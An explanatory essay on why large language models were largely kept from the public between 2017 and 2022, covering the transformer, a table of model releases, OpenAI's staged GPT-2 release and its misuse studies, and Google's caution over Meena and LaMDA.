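# Why large language models stayed inside labs between 2017 and 2022

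## Which language models were built between 2017 and 2022, and who could use them

A language model is a computer system that learns to predict the next piece of a text and can therefore write text of its own. Nearly all of today's language models are based on the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in June 2017. The first transformer-based chatbot to reach a mass public was ChatGPT, which the San Francisco company OpenAI put online on 30 November 2022. In the years between, AI labs kept only some of their models to themselves, though people often describe the period as if they kept all the powerful ones. Google built chatbots that outsiders could not try, but labs also gave away many of their models, and OpenAI sold access to one of the largest. From 2019, a transformer also helped to rank results in Google Search, where users had little reason to notice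 it.

### How the models work

The transformer began as a translation system. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) trained it on about 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs and 36 million English-French pairs, and compared it with other translation software. Their plans for further work included images, audio and video, but not conversation.

Most of the leading translation systems of the time were recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. The tenth step cannot start before the ninth has finished, so chips that can do thousands of calculations at once spend much of their time waiting. Links between distant words are also hard to learn, because the signal has to survive every step in between. The transformer drops the running summary. For each word it computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key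 and a value. It compares the word's query with the keys of all the words in view, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and forms a new description of the word from the weighted average of the values. In symbols:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, d_k is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into weights. The network can do this for every word of a training sentence at the same time. The largest model that Vaswani and colleagues tested had 213 million parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training. It trained in three and a half days on eight graphics processors and beat the best earlier English-to-German results. In the long run, it mattered more that a lab with more chips and more text could use the same design to train a much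 larger network in a reasonable time.

The half of the transformer that writes the translation worked much like a language model, since each position in the output could draw only on the words before it. OpenAI kept that half and dropped the rest. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2018) described the result, GPT. In pretraining, the model learned to predict the next word across more than 7,000 unpublished books. In fine-tuning, it was trained further on a small set of labelled examples for each task, such as answering exam questions or judging whether two sentences mean the same. GPT set new records on nine of the twelve tasks.

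Pretraining took the most computing, a month on eight processors, and OpenAI published the finished model so that others could skip that step. The same post shows how a model trained only to predict the next word can do a task that nobody trained it for. The researchers added "very" to the end of film reviews and checked whether the model rated "positive" or "negative" as the more likely next word. This method classified about 80% of the reviews correctly.

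Google's BERT followed GPT within months and used the other half of the transformer. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, hid 15% of the words in a text and trained the model to guess them from the words on both sides. This made BERT good at interpreting sentences but poorly suited to writing them. Like GPT, it was a component for engineers to build with and was of no use to the public on its own.

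Language models became easier to use as they grew. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that it could take on a new task from a written instruction and a few examples, without fine-tuning. In principle, anyone who could type could now use a language model, so the question of who should have access concerned far more people than programmers.

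A pretrained model only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) addresses this. People compare several answers from the model and mark the better ones, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. For something as loosely defined as a helpful reply, these comparisons are easier to collect than the examples of correct output that ordinary fine-tuning needs. OpenAI used RLHF on GPT-3 to make InstructGPT, which it presented in early 2022.

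None of these stages makes a model truthful. Google Research's *LaMDA* (2022), a post about the company's main chatbot project, acknowledged that language models often produce plausible statements that contradict established sources. The team therefore tracked groundedness, roughly the share of a model's factual claims that known sources support.

### Fifteen models and their first users

Here, "release" means any access for people outside the lab, and "public release" means access open to everyone. A model is downloadable if its developer has published its weights, the file of learned parameters. Anyone with that file can run and alter the model without the lab. With API access, people use the model through the lab's servers, so the lab can screen users, charge them and cut them off.

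| Model | Developer | Parameters | First form of access | Wider access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | OpenAI | about 110 million | Downloadable, June 2018 | At once |
| BERT | Google | 340 million | Downloadable, announced 2 November 2018 | At once |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion | Smallest version downloadable, February 2019 | Full model, 5 November 2019 |
| T5 | Google | 11 billion | Downloadable, October 2019 | At once |
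| Meena | Google | 2.6 billion | Paper only, January 2020 | Never |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | API for approved users, June 2020 | API without a waiting list, November 2021 |
| GPT-J | EleutherAI | 6 billion | Downloadable, mid-2021 | At once |
| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | Announced May 2021; limited demo, 2022 | In the chatbot Bard, March 2023 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | Paper only, December 2021 | Never |
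| PaLM | Google | 540 billion | Paper only, April 2022 | API for selected developers, March 2023 |
| OPT-175B | Meta | 175 billion | Weights for researchers on request, May 2022 | Only smaller versions, May 2022 |
| BLOOM | BigScience | 176 billion | Downloadable, July 2022 | At once |
| Galactica | Meta | 120 billion | Downloadable, with a public demo, November 2022 | At once; demo withdrawn within three days |
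| Claude | Anthropic | undisclosed | Closed test with partner companies, late 2022 | March 2023 |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | undisclosed | Free public website, 30 November 2022 | At once |

The code index Ecosyste.ms lists 11 June 2018 as the creation date of GPT's public repository. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) gives the date of the final GPT-2 release. Accounts of the smallest GPT-2 model's size differ because OpenAI first gave it as 117 million parameters and later listed it as 124 million.

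Six of the fifteen models (GPT, BERT, T5, GPT-J, BLOOM and Galactica) were open to anyone with the skill and the hardware as soon as their makers announced them. The developers wanted people to use them. *Open Sourcing BERT* (Devlin and Chang, 2018) promised that anyone in the world could train their own question-answering system in about 30 minutes on one of Google's cloud chips. The T5 team also published its training data, and *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) gives as its reason that pretrained models are most useful to people who have little data of their own.

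Only four of the models in the table began as just an announcement or a paper: Meena, LaMDA, Gopher and PaLM. All four came from Google or the London lab DeepMind, both owned by Alphabet. The table is a selection of well-known models, and other companies also withheld some of theirs, so the count doesn't measure how common secrecy was. The claim that language models stayed inside labs fits Alphabet's large models of 2020 to 2022 quite well, but it is a poor description of the field as a whole.

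Even Google was willing to put a transformer in front of a vast public about a year after publishing it, provided that the model did not write text for users. In October 2019 the company began using BERT in Search (Abril, 2019, *Google Says Its Latest Tech Tweak Provides Better Search Results*). It started with English searches in the United States, and according to Google's *Understanding searches better than ever before*, BERT would help interpret one in ten of them. For the query "2019 brazil traveler to usa need a visa", the older software had missed the importance of "to" and returned pages for Americans going to Brazil. With BERT, Search returned pages for Brazilians going to the United States. Because BERT wrote nothing that users could read, it could not insult anyone or invent a fact in its own words. When it failed, the user got a less relevant link. For "what state is south of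 Nebraska", for example, its best guess was a community called South Nebraska.

### Degrees of access

This list needs finer categories than "open" and "closed". *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access. Nobody outside the developer can use a fully closed system, even if the developer has announced it, as DeepMind did with Gopher. In a gradual or staged release, the developer publishes a model in steps and studies the effects in between, as with GPT-2, the standard example. Hosted access lets people use the model through the developer's own site, as with ChatGPT. Cloud-based or API access, the original form for GPT-3, lets programmers build the model into their own software and sometimes fine-tune it. A downloadable model leaves the developer's control, though the developer may keep other components, such as the training data. For fully open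 systems, such as GPT-J and BLOOM, the developer releases every component.

A developer can also restrict hosted, API or downloadable access to approved people, as Meta did with the largest OPT model. Solaiman calls this gating and warns that it works badly for downloads, because researchers can pass the file on. Greater openness makes outside research and auditing easier but misuse harder to control, and a developer cannot recall weights once they have spread. The scale is a little uneven, since staged release is a timetable and the other five levels are degrees of access, but it shows that a lab had several choices between publishing only a paper and releasing a public chatbot.

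Solaiman plotted language models by size and date, and found that those with fewer than about six billion parameters were mostly released more openly. More powerful models tended to be closed, especially those from large companies, and limits on access became more common after GPT-2. Her charts leave out fine-tuned models and those trained with RLHF, and she does not present them as complete. She wrote the paper containing these charts at Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models, and had earlier been lead author of OpenAI's study of the GPT-2 release.

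Larger models were more often closed, but six billion parameters was not a strict cutoff. T5, with 11 billion parameters, was open from the start. Meena, less than a quarter of that size, came from the same company three months later and stayed closed. The obvious difference between them is that researchers fine-tuned T5 for their own tasks, whereas Meena was made to chat with people. Size is also hard to separate from ownership, because few organisations except rich companies could afford to train the largest models. Solaiman notes that powerful models may call for more safeguards, and that many of the developers able to build them were large companies that closed them, but her charts cannot separate these two explanations.

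### Two gaps

The five and a half years between the 2017 transformer paper and ChatGPT contain two delays, one from the paper to the first capable chatbot and another from that chatbot to public release.

Meena is a reasonable candidate for the first capable chatbot. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, trained it on 40 billion words of public social media conversation. Crowd workers then judged whether each reply in about a hundred conversations made sense and whether it was specific to what the other party had said. The test for specificity was meant to catch evasive bots, since a program that only answers "I don't know" or "ok" can seem sensible. Averaged over both measures, the full version of Meena scored 79%, humans scored 86%, and the best existing chatbot scored 23 points below Meena.

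*Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) announced these results on 28 January 2020, some 31 months after the transformer paper. No lab had a chatbot of this quality during those months, nearly half of the total period, so fear of misuse or scandal cannot explain why none was released then. Researchers spent that time on technical work. They built a network twelve times as large as the biggest one in the 2017 paper, trained it on far more text, and switched from translation to dialogue.

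The second gap, the 34 months from Meena to ChatGPT, is the one that needs explaining, but its length depends on what counts as capable. Meena's score measures small talk, and the test had weaknesses. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), by Facebook researchers who published a rival chatbot for anyone to download, points out that the people who talked with Meena knew which system it was, and that Google had released neither the model nor the test questions. The gap is 18 months if measured from LaMDA in May 2021. It is less than a year if measured from InstructGPT, as someone who thinks a chatbot is fit for the public only after RLHF would do. Much of the disagreement about why labs waited is about when they had something worth releasing.

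### Evidence and explanations

The best evidence about motives is what labs wrote at the time. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI attributed its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 to "concerns about malicious applications" and added that it was not sure the decision was right. Google said it had not released a public Meena demo because safety and bias were difficult problems, in a sentence that the newsletter Import AI (2020) quoted within days. These statements predate ChatGPT, so knowledge of how it fared cannot have influenced them. However, companies are more willing to announce that they are being careful than that they see no money in a product, so the statements may partly reflect public relations.

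Reporting based on company employees and internal documents helps correct for this. It can reveal disputes that official posts leave out, though the people who talk to journalists often favor one side.

Executives' later recollections need the most care. In 2026 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the podcast Cheeky Pint that Google had in effect already conceived ChatGPT, in the form of LaMDA. He said the company lacked a version fully trained with RLHF, and that the one he saw was too toxic to release. He was speaking more than three years after a rival had beaten Google to the market, and an account in which high standards caused the delay suits him. He also misdated OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, placing it a couple of months before ChatGPT, when Microsoft announced its first investment in July 2019 and its next big one in January 2023. His remark about toxicity is better supported,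 because in January 2022 Google Research described its work on a safety measure for LaMDA as very early.

Five explanations for the second gap recur in this material, and more than one may apply to the same lab. Labs may have feared that spammers, fraudsters and propagandists would misuse the models. Google may have feared for its reputation, since an offensive or false answer would have hurt a trusted company more than a newcomer. The models may have been too unreliable and too toxic for the public until RLHF improved them. There may have been no good business case for a chatbot that was expensive to run, had no obvious source of income and might draw people away from search advertising. Some people in the labs may have wanted to avoid a race, expecting an impressive public product to push every competitor to move faster and take less care.

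## The view that labs withheld models to prevent misuse

The best evidence for this view is OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI cited misuse as its reason for withholding the model, then spent nine months looking for signs that the danger was real.

### The announcement of February 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had the same design as the first GPT but more than ten times the parameters, and OpenAI trained it on the text of 8 million web pages from links that Reddit users had upvoted. Given a sentence or two, the full model of 1.5 billion parameters could continue in the same style for a page or more. But even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, only about half of its attempts were reasonable, and it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

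In the announcement, OpenAI named four ways people might misuse such a model: writing misleading news articles, impersonating others online, filling social media with abusive or faked posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing messages. People could already do all four by hand, but the worry was that a model would let them do so with much less effort. In a small demonstration of its own, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, after which the model could write new ones with a chosen star rating.

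OpenAI therefore published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, along with a technical paper and the code for generating text. It kept back the larger models, the training code and the training data. To support this decision, it quoted its prediction in its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also admitted that other researchers had the skill to reproduce and publish the model. It hoped for a delay during which few organisations would have such a model and AI researchers could discuss what to do about it.

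Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended the decision at greater length in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). His main concern was astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. Companies and governments already did this, but human writers cost money and copied messages are easy to spot. When fake comments flooded a US consultation on net neutrality, their near-identical format exposed them. A language model could write thousands of different comments. Each would need only a sentence or two, so GPT-2's tendency to become incoherent in longer texts would hardly matter. Zelikman expected a copy of the model to appear online within months whatever OpenAI did, but he thought lawmakers could use the time before then.

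### Four releases in nine months

In its February announcement, OpenAI set no date for releasing the rest of GPT-2 and promised only a further public discussion in six months. It introduced the term "staged release" in May and later described the February release as the first stage.

The May release was the model with 355 million parameters. OpenAI judged it riskier than the smallest version but much less risky than the full one, and believed that many others could already train something similar. It listed the factors behind the decision:

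- how easily various users could get coherent text from each size of model, and how much human help this took
- how soon others were likely to replicate the work and publish it
- signs of actual use, including experts' guesses about uses that nobody could observe
- proofs of concept, such as the review generator
- demand for the model for good purposes
- advice from outsiders

OpenAI did not say how much weight it gave each factor or what result would have stopped a release. It published a large collection of text generated by all four sizes of GPT-2, so that researchers could study the output of models they could not yet run.

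OpenAI released the model with 774 million parameters in August. By then it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none of them had published a full-sized copy. Early results on how readers reacted to GPT-2's text had made OpenAI "generally more cautious about releasing language models", it wrote in its announcement. According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), it released the model anyway because it had found no attempts at malicious use and because people were putting the smaller models to good use in tools that completed computer code or corrected grammar.

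The full model followed on 5 November. Other developers had released larger language models since August, but OpenAI said it had kept to its plan so that the field would have a test case of a complete staged release. By then the delay could do little to protect the public, and its main purpose was to set an example for other labs.

Four research institutions worked with OpenAI during the delay. Cornell University studied whether readers believed GPT-2's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon examined its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tested how well software could detect text from fine-tuned versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), OpenAI's main report on the episode, summarised the agreement for partners who received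 a model. They could use it only for approved research and could not pass it on. They had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and show it any paper 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

These terms gave OpenAI a good deal of control over who studied GPT-2 and what they published, and the Cornell and Middlebury researchers co-authored OpenAI's report. Even so, they published several results that were unwelcome for a lab about to release the model.

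### The evidence that OpenAI gathered

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of the group Politiwatch first tested GPT-2 with human help. The model continued a real *New York Times* article, and a person picked the most readable results, much as a propagandist might when editing the model's output. In one group of readers, 72% found the model's articles credible, compared with 83% for real ones.

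The follow-up surveys left out the human editor because a spammer would not check every message. For each of the three larger models, OpenAI generated 300 stories from the first sentence of a *Times* report about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray material such as advertisements. Kreps and McCain recruited 200 people per model through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, and the researchers combined the three ratings into a credibility score out of 10. The average score was 6.07 for the model with 355 million parameters, 6.72 for the one with 774 million and 6.91 for the full model.

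Many readers could not follow the logic of the story they read, and one noticed that theirs described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some suspected fake news, but none said they thought a machine had written it.

OpenAI took these scores as a reason to release the full model. Anyone could already download the 774-million-parameter version, so withholding the full one could prevent only the extra harm it made possible. Going from 355 million to 774 million parameters had raised the score by 0.65. Doubling the size again added 0.19, which could easily be chance with 200 readers per model. The full model would therefore have given little extra help to a propagandist who wanted believable news stories.

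This reasoning is sound up to a point, but a lab could use it to justify releasing a series of ever more capable models, provided that each step was small. The averages also obscure a difference among the best stories. Nineteen readers gave the full model's story top marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the next model down, and someone who picks out the best results cares more about such stories than about the average. Kreps and McCain expected the difference in averages to become statistically significant with more readers. Every story was generated from the same sentence about a ship, so the surveys provide little evidence about other subjects or about phishing emails.

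The Middlebury researchers asked whether extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. They fine-tuned it on white supremacist, Marxist-Leninist, anarchist and jihadist writings, then compared the vocabulary and topics of its output with those of the sources. Each version largely kept to its ideology, though it could slip where a source had presented an opponent's argument to rebut it. This is the most direct support for OpenAI's original fear, because it showed that a small amount of extra training could turn a general model to a harmful purpose. The researchers had not yet tested whether readers would mistake the generated texts for real ones, and their comparison could not show whether the texts would persuade anyone.

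Releasing the model would have been safer if platforms could reliably detect its text. OpenAI built a detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to tell GPT-2's writing from ordinary web pages. The detector was right about 95% of the time when half of the test passages came from GPT-2. OpenAI considered this too low for a detector used alone, and had estimated in August that a usable system would need an accuracy of at least 99.9%.

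Machine-written text is difficult to detect reliably because people write most of the text online. Suppose a machine wrote 10,000 of a million posts, and a detector is right 95% of the time about both human and machine text. It would catch 9,500 of the machine's posts but also flag 49,500 posts by people, so about five in six flagged posts would be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, only about one in eleven would be.

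Detection was also harder outside the laboratory. The detector's accuracy dropped below about 90% for passages shorter than 70 words, and many social media posts are shorter than that. Another OpenAI method, which had scored between 83% and 85%, scored 76% on text from a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Amazon reviews. OpenAI therefore advised platforms to keep using other clues too, such as how fast an account writes and how many accounts share an internet address. Solaiman and colleagues found it somewhat reassuring that large platforms already depended on such clues to catch coordinated abuse, since better fake text would not remove them.

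OpenAI also watched for misuse directly by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. Some people talked about misusing GPT-2, which Solaiman and colleagues attributed to the publicity in February, but the talk had declined by mid-May. These people showed little understanding of the technology. A few announced plans, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had written the code to carry them out. In November it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

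### The charge that it was a publicity stunt

Many researchers thought the talk of danger was a way to get attention. A day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that most academics in the field who commented were hostile. They argued that GPT-2 was only a larger version of a known model, and that OpenAI had no reason for secrecy except to make it seem special.

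OpenAI's handling of the announcement encouraged this suspicion. The announcement ended with a note that OpenAI was hiring. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model before the announcement while refusing access to academics. One of the resulting headlines was "Brace for the robot apocalypse".

Howard thought the academics had missed the point, because a model's effect on society does not depend on whether its design is new. GPT-2 had little technical novelty, but it showed the public what existing methods could do, and every non-specialist he had spoken to was amazed.

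Publicity may explain the tone of the GPT-2 announcement, but OpenAI also did much that a publicity stunt would not have required. It had predicted in its Charter, almost a year before GPT-2, that it would publish less for safety reasons. Howard pointed out that the lead author of a major report on malicious uses of AI worked at OpenAI and had been heavily involved in the decision. After the announcement, OpenAI spent months negotiating with partners and published results that showed how persuasive and adaptable the model was. It became a capped-profit company in March 2019, which gave it more reason to keep valuable technology to itself, yet it gave GPT-2 away in November, nine months after the announcement.

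The critics had a stronger case about the evidence. EFF objected that OpenAI's February announcement listed general risks with nothing like a rigorous assessment. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, later largely agreed. He wrote in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024) that the team had named the right misuses but had not run enough experiments to justify each one. For instance, it had compared synthetic news with real articles but had tested nothing to support its warning about impersonation. Clark had by then co-founded Anthropic, a rival AI company, and was using the episode to argue against strict early regulation, so he had some reason to stress the mistake. Still, the gap he described is plain in the original announcement.

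Anthropic had stronger evidence of danger when it restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. It reported that the model had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* contrasts this with GPT-2, for which the harms were still predictions.

### The cost to outside researchers

EFF's larger complaint was that secrecy prevented other people from studying the danger. It also rejected the term "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security. In that field, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker, waits for a fix and then publishes. Nobody could fix the public's vulnerability to fake text in this way, and OpenAI had set no date for publication.

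Howard saw more merit in the same comparison, because a few months' warning would let people prepare even without a repair. But he estimated that training a copy would cost around $100,000, allowing for trial and error. A foreign government planning to disrupt an election could easily afford that, while many of the people trying to defend against such a campaign could not and would have to go without the model. Howard concluded that he did not know whether OpenAI should release it.

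Withholding GPT-2 hurt defenders to the extent that they needed the model itself to detect machine-written text. Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate of Brown University, told MIT Technology Review that large language models were the best tools for detecting text written by such models, so withholding them slowed countermeasures more than copying. Support for this came from Grover, a model that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington revealed in May 2019. They trained it to write fake news so that they could learn to detect it, and their largest version recognised text from Grover models 92% of the time.

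OpenAI's tests indicated that researchers could do much of the work on detection without the full GPT-2 model. RoBERTa, which anyone could download, detected GPT-2's output better than a version of GPT-2 of similar size did, even though it was not built for writing text. Detectors trained on text from smaller versions of GPT-2 did worse on the largest model's output, so researchers needed examples from that model. They had to wait three months for these, until OpenAI supplied them in May. Without the full model, they also could not study what happened when someone fine-tuned it.

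Giving vetted researchers access to the model would have answered much of this objection, and people on both sides proposed it. EFF asked OpenAI to give academics full access. Zelikman, who wanted the model withheld from the public, also favored sharing it with non-profit institutions under contract. OpenAI made such agreements with very few institutions, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that negotiating each one separately would be hard on a larger scale.

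### The students who copied GPT-2

In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown with no previous experience in language modelling, published their own model of 1.5 billion parameters. They adapted Grover's code and rebuilt the training data from Reddit links, as OpenAI had described. *OpenGPT-2* estimates that the computing, which Google provided through a research programme, was worth about $50,000. On most tests, the students' model predicted text about as well as GPT-2.

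The Brown University graduate students who copied GPT-2 argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to copy, and that they had shown it was not. They reasoned that many others could do the same, so publishing would help defenders without giving much to attackers. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, similarly notes that a malicious group with enough skill and computing power could have copied the model. In 2023, people were still downloading the students' substitute for OpenAI's secret training data almost 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

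Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced in June 2019 that he had trained a copy of GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July unless someone persuaded him not to. He had spent about 200 hours and up to €800 of his own money on it, using computing power lent by Google. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong that quotes him at length, describes how he changed his mind. An hour's conversation with three OpenAI employees softened his views but did not change his plan. He then spoke with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, and decided not to publish. Leahy had come to believe that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous system, and that researchers needed a habit of respecting one another's safety concerns before then. He considered this more important than GPT-2 itself.

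Leahy's decision not to release his copy of GPT-2 had little effect, because the copy was poor. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a long passage, GPT-2's error score was 8.6 and his model's was 109. In his *Addendum*, Leahy blamed his training setup and some beginner's mistakes in the evaluation, and doubted that his model wrote as well as even the smallest GPT-2. Some commenters on LessWrong called his decision symbolic. His attempt shows that a published method and enough hardware did not guarantee a working copy, so withholding the weights did hinder some people. Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI, the group behind the openly published GPT-J. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* rejects delay as a defence and argues that society should fix its weakness to manipulation directly.

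OpenAI had predicted in February that others would copy the model, so the Brown release did not refute its reasoning, but it did limit what the strategy could achieve. The public had no model of GPT-2's full size for about six months. For roughly the last two months of the nine-month delay, OpenAI was withholding a model when people could get one of the same size elsewhere. Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chipmaker Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that a staged release did little for work so easy to copy, though it might set a useful precedent. Similar delays would also become harder to maintain as training costs fell. By Clark's rough estimate, training a model like GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in 2019 and $250 five years later.

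Clark suspects that secrecy even encouraged the copying, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. His examples are the Brown model, Grover, and CTRL, a more controllable language model that the software company Salesforce released in September 2019. His explanation fits the Brown students, who set out to show that copying was feasible, but it fits the other two less well. Grover's developers held back their largest versions at first and gave other researchers early access, and Salesforce published an analysis of the social effects of such models alongside CTRL. OpenAI's example seems to have provoked some developers and made others more careful.

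### Why nobody saw any misuse

There are at least three possible explanations for why OpenAI found no misuse: the fear was mistaken, the delay prevented misuse, or the monitoring missed it.

The delay in releasing the full GPT-2 seems to have prevented little misuse, at least among the people OpenAI could observe. If they had been eager to misuse it, some should have used the 774-million-parameter version, which was public from August and which readers found almost as credible as the full model. OpenAI saw nobody turn that version into a tool for spam or phishing. The delay did give researchers time to study detection and persuasion, but they did not produce a detector that platforms could rely on by itself.

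Misuse by skilled criminals and state agencies is harder to assess, because they do not plan their work on public forums. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, and it admitted that it could not rule out hidden misuse. If a government did secretly use such a model for propaganda in 2019, OpenAI's fear was justified, but withholding GPT-2 was a poor way to prevent it, because state agencies and skilled criminals were the groups best able to train a copy.

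The evidence best supports the view that OpenAI foresaw real misuses but expected them too soon. In 2024, Clark wrote that all four misuses OpenAI had listed had happened, though mostly with much better models that came much later. He added that they had so far mattered less than he had expected. The most disruptive use, producing low-quality text to make money online, was not on OpenAI's list. Clark thinks he and his colleagues went wrong by imagining a malicious version of OpenAI with the same skills and resources, whereas misuse spread when simple tools reached people who had neither.

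OpenAI had better grounds for its list of dangers than for treating them as urgent. In 2019, Solaiman and colleagues reported that GPT-2 still needed a lot of human supervision to produce consistently convincing template messages, so it would have saved a spammer little effort. They also warned that an easy public interface could one day let unskilled attackers use such models, but they could not say when.

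### How much of the wider delay this explains

The GPT-2 case shows that fear of misuse could make a lab hold back a model, but not that this fear kept chatbots from the public. OpenAI finished releasing GPT-2 more than two months before Google announced its chatbot Meena, so the episode ended before the period that most needs explaining.

For a while, other developers followed OpenAI's lead. The AI company Hugging Face kept some of its models private, and the Israeli startup AI21 Labs released only a version of its text generator no larger than the GPT-2 and Grover models already available. According to The Decoder, the industry then moved towards testing models and adding safeguards before releasing them, instead of making staged release the standard method. OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API in 2020. From then on, a lab concerned about misuse could change how it gave access to a model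 instead of refusing access altogether.

Fear of misuse is also a weaker reason to withhold a chatbot than a downloadable model, because a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers keeps control of it. Google could have offered Meena this way and limited how much text each person generated. It gave safety and bias problems as its reason for not releasing a demo, and those concern what a chatbot might say to an ordinary user at least as much as what a propagandist might do with it.

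## The view that Google feared for its reputation

Google said it kept Meena private because of concerns about safety and bias, but many people have since argued that the company was afraid of looking bad. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made this argument in a January 2023 tweet that appears in Fast Company Middle East's *Why Meta’s Yann LeCun isn’t buying the AI doomer narrative*. He wrote that established companies had "less to gain and more to lose than cash-hungry startups" from public demos with major flaws. He thought Google and Meta could have released something like ChatGPT but chose not to.

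The possible loss was large. Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in nearly $283 billion in 2022, most of it from search advertising, according to a March 2023 Wall Street Journal report republished by Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. A scandal that cost Alphabet 1% of its revenue would have cost $2.8 billion a year, while a startup had less to lose. Google's size also made an incident more likely. More than 500 million people a month used Google Assistant, its voice-controlled helper. If a chatbot inside it had given one in a million of them a shocking reply each month, it would have produced more than 500 such replies, any of which could have reached the news as a screenshot.

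Google likely had less to gain from releasing a chatbot than a startup with no customers, which could win new ones by impressing people, because most people who liked a Google chatbot would already have been using Google.

### How good Meena was

Whether Google was careful or timid in January 2020 depends partly on how good Meena was. A narrow test produced the headline figures, 79% for Meena and 86% for people, which make Meena look almost ready for the public.

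The score averages how often a chatbot's replies made sense and how often they were specific. The crowd workers who gave the ratings knew they were talking to an experimental chatbot. The chatbot opened with "Hi!", and the conversation ran for 14 to 28 turns on any subject the worker liked. "That's nice" is a sensible reply to "I love tennis", but it did not count as specific because it would fit dozens of other remarks, while a reply that mentioned Roger Federer did count. A reply that made no sense was automatically marked as unspecific.

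The human figure comes from 100 conversations that 21 volunteers from inside the company held with one another, which crowd workers then rated. The volunteers made sense 97% of the time but were specific only 75% of the time, for an average of 86%. The comparison is a little unfair to Meena, because the volunteers knew they were talking to a person, while people who talk to a chatbot sometimes make odd remarks to test it.

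The basic version of Meena scored 72%. It tended to repeat itself late in a conversation, and in one case it kept saying that it would love to go to Japan while the other person accused it of lying. Adiwardana and colleagues raised the score to 79% by changing how the program chose its words and adding a rule that threw out repetitive replies.

This score does not measure whether a chatbot is offensive or dangerous. During the tests of the full version, a separate filter removed replies that looked sensitive or toxic, and the researchers gave nobody a reason to provoke the bot. The public would have provoked it more. In 2016 users had goaded Microsoft's chatbot Tay into expressing support for Hitler, and some Google employees had that case in mind. Meena could be nearly as sensible and specific as a person in a friendly chat and still seriously embarrass Google within a day of its release.

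Adiwardana and Luong also wrote that Google, although it was not offering a demo, was considering whether to publish the model's weights in the coming months to help other researchers. This fits the reputation view rather well. A lab that mainly feared misuse would have preferred a demo, because it could shut a demo down but could not recall published weights. Worry about headlines might instead favor publishing the weights, since a demo's replies would come directly from Google. The evidence is slim, because it rests on one sentence in a blog post and Google never published the weights either.

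### The dispute over releasing the chatbot

Meena began around 2018 as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, who signed the Meena paper as Daniel Adiwardana. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, later joined him, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA as it grew. According to the Journal's report, carried by Fox Business, the two told colleagues that such programs would transform how people searched the web and used computers. They pushed Google to give outside researchers access to the chatbot, tried to get it into Google Assistant, and later asked for a public demo.

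Executives turned them down several times, saying at least once that the chatbot did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Those standards came from Google's AI Principles, seven commitments that Pichai had announced in 2018, around the time employees revolted over a military contract for identifying drone targets. One commitment was that Google's AI tools would be "built and tested for safety".

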